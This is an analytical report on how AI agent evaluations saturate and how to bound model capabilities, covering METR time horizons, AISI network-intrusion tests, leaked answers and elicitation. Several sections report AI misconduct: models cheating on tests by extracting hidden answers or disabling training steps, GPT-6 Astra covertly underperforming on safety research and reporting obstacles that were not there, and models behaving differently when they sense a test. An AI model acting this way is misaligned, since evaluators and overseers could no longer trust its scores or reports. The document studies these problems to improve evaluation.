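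The rejections do show that maintainers have to consider how easily the next person can edit the program, while automatic tests check only whether it works today.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In 2026 METR proposed comparing rival agents by giving them the same piece of real work and measuring what they cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the measure, called the *expenditure horizon*, as the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human only below that budget. METR based the idea on its earlier tests, in which agents often beat people on cheap, simple tasks but fell behind as budgets grew and the tasks got harder.

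Unlike a pass mark, the measure gives credit for partial progress and expresses human labour, the cost of running the agent and the computing power for experiments in a single unit.

METR estimated how much work went into the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for every 1% of speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time went on ideas that didn't work.

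METR then gave six AI models the record-holding code from March 2026 and up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

The top figure, $3,300 or about 22 hours of labour, is consistent with the others. If a person needs $2,500 for each 1% gain, matching Opus 4.8's total gain would take about $3,750, so the model's horizon can't be higher than that. With the full $10,000, a person would gain about 4%.

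METR stresses that its estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and the results depend directly on it. If people needed $5,000 for each 1% gain, the upper bound on Opus 4.8's horizon would double to $7,500. METR puts the total cost of human effort on the speedrun at about $250,000, but the volunteers' 33-fold speedup is equivalent to about 350 successive gains of 1%, which would cost nearly $900,000 at $2,500 each. Unless the estimates are inconsistent, early gains must have been much cheaper than recent ones. The agents started after people had found most of the easy improvements, so the test was fairly hard.

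The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, which is better than the SWE-bench result. But the maintainer found many of them unoriginal and said most were adjustments to settings, except for one clever low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

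These results are already old, since METR tested neither Claude Opus 5 nor any of the GPT-6 models. The Decoder expects newer models to do better because they waste less effort on dead ends. A single project is also weak evidence about work in general. Training speed is easy to measure, so the speedrun is much tidier than most of what OpenAI's researchers delegate.

Perhaps the biggest limitation is that the agents worked alone. Researchers normally decide when to use an agent, discard its bad ideas and take over when it gets stuck. In theory, a person who does this well should get more from a budget than the person or the agent could alone. METR is wary of assuming so, because some of its earlier studies found that people with AI did worse than people without it. METR says testing this would require a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without agents.

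## What a test shows once models pass nearly all of it

Once a test is saturated, a model's score gives only a *lower bound* on its ability. A score in the middle of the range also gives an *upper bound*, because the tasks the model failed show roughly where its ability ends. If a high-jump bar only goes up to 1.8 metres, someone who clears it at that height might be able to jump 1.81 metres or 2.4.

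### What a perfect score proves

Even the lower bound is weaker than it looks. An agent that passes all 19 tasks in a test could still be a bit unreliable and have had some luck. If it has the same chance *p* of passing each task, and the tasks are independent, its chance of passing all *n* of them is *pⁿ*. Statisticians usually dismiss values of *p* that would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. The lowest value left is:

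p = 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 1 − 3/n

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 19 tasks, the shortcut gives 84% and the exact formula gives 85%.

| Tasks passed, with no failures | Lowest success rate the result supports |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 19 | 85% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 300 | 99% |

A perfect score on 19 tasks is therefore compatible with an agent that never fails or one that fails about one task in seven. Ten passes out of 19 would put the success rate between about 29% and 76%, which is a wide range but has an upper limit below 100%.

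Perfect scores can hide large differences between models too. An agent with a true success rate of 90% has a 14% chance of passing all 19 tasks, and one with a rate of 99% has an 83% chance. If both pass every task, they tie, even though the first agent fails ten times as often as the second.

The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If all 19 are variations on one puzzle, an agent that knows how to solve that puzzle will pass them all, and the result provides little more evidence than a single pass. The bound also applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. To conclude anything about longer tasks, testers have to assume how quickly the success rate falls with length.

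That assumption matters a lot. Suppose all 19 tasks take a person 12 hours. If agents fail at a constant rate, as in Ord's model, a perfect score supports a 50% time horizon of at least 53 hours. With the flatter curve that METR's figures gave for Claude Opus 4.6, the same score supports at least 230 hours. Both estimates extrapolate from the same results, on tasks no longer than 12 hours. A perfect score sets no upper bound under either curve. In Ord's model, an agent with a 600-hour horizon has a 77% chance of a perfect score, compared with 97% for one with a 6,000-hour horizon, so the test would usually give both the same score.

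### How METR's test filled up

METR ran into this problem over about six months. In December 2025 it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. The top of the margin of error was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to a lack of data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. When METR (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer in January, the top of the margin fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

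The improvement lasted about three weeks. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 14.5 hours and a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. According to the update log on its results page, METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting on 3 March, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours and narrowed the interval to between 5 and 66 hours. The top of the interval was still 5.5 times the estimate, a higher ratio than Opus 4.5 had before METR added the new tasks.

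The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the test has many tasks shorter than 12 hours, and the model's results on those rule out low values. Only failures on long tasks can rule out high values, and there were few such failures. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the original estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

The individual results are easier to interpret than the estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. Even the unsolved tasks set only a loose upper bound on its ability. The rule of three also applies to failures, so a model that fails all six of METR's usual runs at a task could still have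 a true success rate as high as 39%.

Most of the human times for long tasks are estimates, and errors in them also distort the results. They weaken the measured link between task length and success, which flattens the fitted curve. For a model that passes most of the suite, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon comes out too long. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggests that correcting for this could cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although it can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. A 30% cut would leave Opus 4.6 with a horizon of a little over eight hours. The shortage of long tasks is probably a bigger source of random error, since ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by only 14%.

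Along with its May warning about readings above 16 hours, METR gave an estimate of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. Marcus called this a red herring, because the test had reached the limit of what it could measure only at 50% success and still had plenty of range at 80% or 95%.

Marcus is right that the test could still measure reliability. Opus 4.6 solved ten of Cotra's 19 long tasks only some of the time, and Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, well within the range of task lengths. But people who assess dangerous abilities often need to know whether a model can do something at all. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, and one success may be all an attacker needs.

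### The UK's simulated networks

A test can also go almost directly from unsolved to solved. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, builds simulated company networks and tests whether agents can break into them. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

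AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth.

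Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The five hours in the headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's usual safeguards against helping with attacks were off, and no human defenders were watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started inside a network that was already partly compromised.

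AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It suspects that the models can do more than it observed, partly because they carried out original security research, which it had not seen before. That seems reasonable for the test as AISI ran it, but the runs don't show that the models can break in from outside or go unnoticed by a team actively looking for intruders.

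Repeated runs on one network can also give too much confidence. Twelve successes out of twelve support a success rate of at least 78% on Zero Energy. But all twelve runs were on the same network, so they count as only one sample of hardened networks in general, and one success out of one supports a lower bound of only 5%. Testing a second network with different defences would add more information than another dozen runs on this one.

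Easier tests had made the gap between the OpenAI models look small. The security company Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra a set of short challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol scored 94% on simulated network attacks and Astra scored 100%. No model could have beaten Sol by more than six percentage points on that test, whereas on Zero Energy Sol's success rate was 0% and Astra's was 100%.

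Irregular's results also help answer the question that AISI's test left open. On evasion, which an intruder would need to get past defenders, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Both models could have scored much higher on that part of the test, so the lack of improvement is more informative than the perfect score. Irregular also reported that the abilities it saw did not extend to successfully attacking fully hardened targets.

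### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

A score near the top of a test is meaningful only if the answer key is right, because mistakes in the key can make scores level off while the models may still be improving. Lee reports that OpenAI's models scored 86.4% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, in 2023, 88.7% in 2024 and 90.2% in 2025. Someone who didn't know that some MMLU questions were faulty might have concluded that the models' progress was slowing.

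Models are now good enough to find some of these errors themselves. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions. If three of the 50 official solutions had stayed wrong, even a perfect physicist would have scored 94%, and people might have assumed that three of the problems were beyond AI.

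Corrections like these introduce their own bias if testers recheck only the answers they marked wrong, because the score can then rise but never fall. A model that made the same mistake as the official solution would keep its point. To avoid this, testers can also recheck a random sample of the answers they marked right, but this is expensive when each one takes an expert a day.

Leaked answers cause the opposite problem, a false pass. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs screened by human reviewers, was for a while the standard coding test for agents. Its tasks come from open-source projects, so the problems and the original fixes are on the internet, where AI companies collect training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes, or details of the tasks, from memory.

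OpenAI also examined 138 of the tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in about 59% of them. Some of the automatic tests, for example, rejected any solution that didn't use a particular function name, even though the task never mentioned it. That makes about 82 of the 500 tasks faulty, so an honest agent that failed all of them couldn't score above about 84%.

The two problems make each other worse. An agent that writes its own correct fix will probably choose a different function name and fail, while an agent that remembers the original fix will pass. Near the top of such a test, a higher score can reflect better memory rather than better programming.

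Testers can avoid leaks by using material newer than the model's training data. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and described the test as saturated. The same model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with software vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

The missing 61 points may be the share that the model had memorised, or the newer vulnerabilities may be harder because developers have been fixing the easy ones. Testing the model on older vulnerabilities of matched difficulty that nobody had published before its training ended would help separate the two explanations. Either way, 39% is more useful for comparing future models, because it leaves room for them to do better or worse.

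### Why replacement tests arrive late

Good tests now take longer to build than models take to solve them. METR released its enlarged suite on 29 January 2026, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to the end of February, already called it nearly saturated. The next version came out on 20 November, more than six months after METR warned about readings above 16 hours. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models' horizon would have grown by a factor of about 3.5 in that time.

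Measuring how long people take to complete long tasks is expensive. Lee estimated in April that a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 per human attempt, based on METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, and doubted that experienced programmers would give up weeks of work for it. METR later offered $200 to $350 an hour. At those rates, one attempt at a 200-hour task costs $40,000 to $70,000. METR obtained formal human baselines for only three of its new tasks.

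By the rule of three, an agent would have to pass about 60 tasks to support a success rate of 95% on 200-hour tasks. Four human attempts at each task would cost between $9.6 million and $16.8 million in total, and more if some people failed and METR had to pay for extra attempts. A strong model might then pass nearly all of the tasks within months.

METR can save most of this money by asking experts to estimate the times, but then the errors return at the end of the scale where the best models are. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially as suites add longer tasks. These plots show whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. If the longer tasks aren't harder, adding them provides little information about what a model can't do.

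### Longer tasks, open-ended scores and direct contests

Longer tasks are the most direct remedy, since an upper bound needs tasks that the best models fail. Kinniment and colleagues did this in November, with tasks of up to 200 hours. It's unclear how much further this approach can go. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that its tasks are self-contained, while most months-long human work involves other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works alone. METR's tasks include no conversation with a person, so they can't show which.

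Cotra raises a deeper problem, that very long tasks may really be collections of shorter ones. Several people couldn't usefully split up the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the one before. But a team on a month-long software project can write a design document, divide up the parts and work on them at the same time. If long projects can always be divided this way, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some managing and others doing the work. Testing those agents on 200-hour tasks would then add little to what the 80-hour tasks had shown.

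Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it. Dividing a six-month project into parts that people could do without that understanding might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large *team* would need, so that a task wouldn't count as harder just because it involves more work. This would make human baselines even more expensive, since testers would have to hire a team.

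Open-ended scores have no pass mark. In the NanoGPT speedrun that The Decoder described, a better agent could always have gained more. METR also didn't have to pay anyone to create a human baseline, an advantage over 200-hour tasks, because volunteers had kept a public record of their improvements. But open-ended problems can run out too. When agents stop finding improvements, it may be because the agents are weak or because hardly any improvements are left.

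Direct contests between models can continue as long as someone can tell the results apart. They are good for choosing the best available model but, like any ranking, they don't give an upper bound on capability.

In a more demanding security test, an agent attacks a network while people or other agents defend it. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation of Zero Energy and to start some runs outside the network and others inside, according to Mathur. The December test had no defenders. Adding them would make the test harder to saturate, because defenders can improve along with the attackers. AISI would then have to measure the defenders too, since an agent could fail because it was weak or because the defenders were unusually good.

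## Whether a measured score is the best a model can do

If a model succeeds without cheating, that proves it can do the task, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't. The scaffold might have lacked a tool, the budget might have run out, or the model might not have tried. Any test's upper bound on capability comes from failures, so it is only as reliable as the testers' efforts to help the model pass. Most sources of error lower a score, and the main exception is undetected cheating, which raises it.

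### Scaffold, budget and attempts

Testers use the term *elicitation* for getting a model to perform as well as it can. Part of it is choosing a scaffold, since a poor one makes the score too low. METR considers several before each evaluation, from a simple loop called ReAct to commercial coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. The choice of scaffold can affect the score more than the choice of model. R&D World reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on a benchmark when it worked alone and 91.9 in a mode that delegates parts of the job to subagents. The older GPT-5.5 scored 88.0, so changing the mode added almost four times as many points as changing the model.

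A small budget also makes scores too low. Testers often set the budget in *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The scaffold condensed the record of earlier steps when it grew too long, and a model could submit up to 999 answers per run. The researchers ran each model ten times on every task and, in half of the runs, told it whether each answer was right.

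The table shows how much the average score rose between the top of the usual budget range and the new limit. The last column converts each gain to points per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
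| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line jobs) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench's budget rose by only about a third, which may be why it seems to have little left to gain. Relative to that increase, its scores rose almost as fast as those on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the budget limit. The FrontierMath result is also rough. The researchers used only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems, and the gain varied widely from model to model.

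Newer models generally gained more from a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier than most of their successors. A test with a small, fixed budget can therefore understate the progress between generations.

Spending more doesn't always raise the score, though. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) looked at security agents on two benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, success rose with spending because the agents could explore for longer and recover from setbacks. On BOTS v1, where agents investigate attacks by searching records of computer activity, more expensive runs did not reliably score higher. The extra money often went to more searches after the agent had already missed the key piece of information, a mistake that a better scaffold might fix but more spending won't.

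The number of attempts can make a score too low or too high, depending on what it is supposed to measure. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated answers added 9 points when the models got no feedback and 25 when they learned whether each answer was right. Some of those gains could come from guessing. Counting one success in several attempts as a pass is fair for hacking, where the hacker can see whether a break-in has worked, but much too generous for medical advice, where nobody tells the agent which of its answers to keep.

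The main results count a run as solved if any of its answers was right. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

Some agents give up on a task with ample resources left. METR (2025) published agent transcripts that include 32 cases of models doing this without being prompted to. A tester who looked only at the scores would have counted these as ordinary failures.

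### Cheating

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026 but could not get a robust figure because the model cheated too often. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run on its ReAct scaffold.

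The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheated runs:

| Treatment of cheated runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the usual rule put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

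Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It passes honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures and 70% if they count as successes. The rate it could achieve honestly is probably between the two, because it might have solved the task without cheating in some of those four runs, but probably not all. Discarding the cheated runs gives 50%, which assumes that the agent would have done as well in them as in the others. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, 50% is too high. When METR discarded cheated runs, it also had no data left for several of the long tasks that matter most.

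Even the lowest figure can be trusted only if the testers catch every cheat. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built an AI tool to search its old test transcripts for cheating. People confirmed each case the tool flagged, but CAISI warns that it may have missed others. METR's 2025 collection includes 8,229 runs that METR presumed were clean without checking them by hand, and METR expects about 6% of those labels, or nearly 500, to be wrong.

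Models also differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 25 test scenarios. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both at 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, and that Gray Swan says it funds these public evaluations itself.

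Differences this large could easily change a ranking. Suppose two agents can each solve half of a test's tasks honestly, and every task has a loophole that the testers haven't noticed. An agent that cheats on 0.8% of the tasks it can't solve will score 50.4%, and one that cheats on 62.8% of them will score 81%. Real tests have fewer loopholes, so nobody can correct a model's score by subtracting its Gray Swan rate. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. But a high rate is a good reason to read a model's transcripts before trusting its score.

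Gray Swan argues in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the rate of cheating should be very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheats on 0.8% of opportunities has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also perform below its ability without disclosing it. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did this on some safety research. Researchers had noticed it abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher had used it for days to study sabotage by AI models and made no progress, then progressed quickly after switching to another model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

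OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same technical content, but the names in the code, the comments and the documentation presented one as safety research and the other as research into making AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing, according to results the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

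Open refusals explain only a little of the gap, which was still 5 points after OpenAI removed them. It shrank to 0.75 points when OpenAI also removed every run in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Adding an instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI's simplest explanation is therefore that the model was too cautious. It found no evidence that the model was hiding its abilities to influence decisions about its release, though it could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

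Whatever the motive, anyone who had run only the safety versions would have reported 10% for a model that could manage at least 16% on equivalent work. The model's best may be higher than 16%, because some other reluctance that the comparison couldn't reveal might have lowered its scores on both versions.

Another experiment supports the view that the model had the ability all along. OpenAI took the changes that a particular training dataset made to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and subtracted them from the finished GPT-6 Astra. Its scores on the safety tasks rose and the gap disappeared, IT之家 reports. OpenAI doesn't know exactly what caused the problem, since further experiments didn't show that this dataset alone could explain it.

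### Awareness of being tested

Models increasingly write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test. GPT-6 Astra did this much more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Transformer notes that its true rate may be even higher because it puts less of its reasoning into words. GPT-6 Astra's successor shows more signs of this awareness, according to the OpenAI safety report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

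A model that recognises a test might try harder than it would for a customer, or it might do less if a high score seemed likely to have unwelcome consequences. An honest success still shows that the model can do the task, since knowing that someone is watching isn't enough to solve a problem. Failures are harder to interpret because the model may have held back.

The problem is worse in tests of what a model *chooses* to do. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that had early access to GPT-6 Astra, concluded that the model's awareness made Apollo's tests less informative. Cheating rates are also open to this doubt. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's scenarios, which could mean that it rarely cheats or only that it rarely cheats when it suspects a test. Testers would need to compare its behaviour there with records of ordinary work to find out which.

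### Unreleased models

Even a perfect measurement of every public model can miss the most capable models, which may not be public. The three internal models in METR's November investigation of Anthropic were better than any the public had seen, according to the careers and research nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

Leaving such models out makes the frontier look lower and can also change the apparent trend. thezvi notes that adding the recent internal models raised the estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. With public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

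Companies may also get more out of a model than outsiders can, because they can afford to run it for longer and in more copies. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, puts their advantage at something like 10,000 times as much computing power. The figure is offhand, but even a much smaller advantage would let them exceed the budgets in most public tests.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for its unreleased models, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but removed much of the evidence from the public version of the report. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says publishing the details could help others speed up too.

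Regular access for independent testers would help. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models. Such a review goes out of date quickly. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best models' horizon would have grown about fivefold between mid-March and early December.

### What evaluators must report to support an upper bound

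An evaluator who says that a model *can't* do something has to rule out the other explanations for its failure. That requires reporting at least:

1. The score at several budgets, up to the most that a serious user could spend. The curve should be flat by the end. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat if the last doubling of the budget implies a gain of less than one point per tenfold increase. A final rise from 40% to 40.2% would qualify, but a rise to 40.5% would not.
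2. The scaffolds and tools that the evaluator tried, how many attempts the model had, and whether it learned which answers were right.
3. How the evaluator searched for cheating, how many cases turned up, and what the score would be if those runs counted as failures, as successes or not at all.
4. The evidence that the model was trying. This could include counts of refusals and early exits, results on the same tasks under different framings, and a review of the model's reasoning. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, an AI review of its reasoning helped METR judge that strategic underperformance was unlikely.
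5. Which version of the model the evaluator tested, whether its safeguards were on, and whether the developer had a stronger model at the time.

Even then, the bound covers only methods someone has tried. A flat curve may reflect a poor scaffold, and someone may build a better one a month after the evaluation. A cautious evaluator therefore leaves a margin between the best measured score and the level that would be dangerous.

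Evidence from outside the test can narrow the range. METR had no robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol but still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgement was reasonable, but OpenAI had supplied the scores and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this arrangement and said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions.

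## Whether success on checkable tasks carries over to work that needs judgement

Most agent tests use checkable tasks because software can mark them easily. Plenty of important work can't be marked that way. The head of a laboratory, for example, may not learn for years whether they chose the right project. If success on checkable tasks carries over to such choices, the growth in time horizons is a good guide to what agents will soon be able to do. If it doesn't, agents could pass every coding test and still need people to tell them what to build.

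### Why people disagree

Success on checkable tasks may carry over because the long ones already take some judgement. An agent that rebuilds a 16,000-line program has to plan, notice when an approach is failing and decide what to try instead. Models that do well on one kind of test also tend to do well on others, and METR found in 2025 that they were improving about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. Whether success carries over matters because, as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes, many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves.

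Sceptics point out that companies train the models with reinforcement learning, which needs a reward. A reward is hard to give when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) described reasoning models as a major advance, particularly on complex problems whose answers are easy to verify. Marcus suspects much of the recent progress came from adding tools such as code interpreters and verification, which would help most where there is something to run or verify.

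The sceptics get some support from Epoch AI, which looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found none on WeirdML, where the models had no external tools. This may be because developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on that setup. If so, the recent gains didn't fully carry over even to other checkable work, since software marks WeirdML automatically. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

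The tests may also overestimate what agents can do. *Benchmarking real work* argues that HCAST, the source of many of METR's tasks, might do this for long jobs because it has too few "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to mark. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use as it stood, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low general quality.

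### Designing evaluations and weighing arguments

METR's November 2026 update included judgement tasks that matter for automating AI research. One was designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. The summary also says that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

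Those two statements are hard to reconcile. The standard applied may be lower than what the staff would need before using a design themselves, or "none" may be a blunt summary of some close calls. Either way, the best designs are now near the standard METR wants and clearly better than last year's. A count of useful designs would not show that improvement while it stayed at zero, and could then jump after a fairly small gain in quality.

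The graders were well placed to judge, since they design evaluations for a living, but there is no human comparison. Skilled people from outside METR might also struggle to produce an evaluation that its staff would use, because they don't know what the staff have already tried.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, which was one of the five tasks METR gave Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected short texts that defend a position in fields such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, along with critiques of each one. Experts rated 951 critiques. They gave each an overall mark and also rated:

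- centrality, or how important the point under attack is to the position
- strength, or how well the attack succeeds
- correctness and clarity
- "dead weight", or how much of the text is beside the point
- whether the critique sticks to a single issue

A model rates the same critiques, and software compares its ratings with the expert's. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the formula for critiques that the expert found reasonably clear:

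loss = 0.5|Δoverall| + 0.2|Δ(centrality × strength)| + 0.1|Δclarity| + 0.1|Δcorrectness| + 0.05|Δdead weight| + 0.05|Δsingle issue|

Each Δ is the gap between the model's rating and the expert's, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a lower loss is better. Because centrality is multiplied by strength, even a very strong attack on a side issue gets a low score. If the expert rated clarity below 0.5, only the overall mark and clarity count.

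Suppose a critique confidently attacks a position's central claim with a bad argument. The expert gives it 0.8 for centrality, 0.1 for strength, 0.3 for correctness and 0.2 overall. A model agrees on centrality but gives 0.6 for strength, 0.7 for correctness and 0.6 overall. If they agree on everything else, the loss is 0.2 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.32, which is large on a scale that ends at 1.

Once the experts have recorded their ratings, this judgement task becomes checkable, and developers can train on it. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple fine-tuning improved a model's ratings, mostly because it got better at recognising low-quality critiques, many of them written by models. The improvement remained when the researchers rewrote the critiques, so the model wasn't just reacting to style. Developers could use a judge like this to supply rewards for further training.

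That result counts against the view that reinforcement learning can't improve judgement. But it isn't evidence that success on checkable tasks carries over to judgement, because the model was trained on examples of the same kind of judgement it was tested on. A model trained to match experts also gets no reward for being right when the experts are wrong.

### Choosing research projects

AI researchers use the term *research taste* for the ability to pick worthwhile questions and informative experiments. *TastyBench* describes taste as a multiplier on computing power, because someone who runs the right experiment learns more from the same hardware.

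One way to test taste is to ask whether a model prefers the same projects as experienced researchers. For the TASTE benchmark, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and recruited researchers to rate them. At first, the ratings predicted other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Anthropic then had the raters discuss and revise their scores, and kept only the comparisons they were confident about. It estimates that researchers agree with the labels on the final 92 pairs of proposals 77% of the time.

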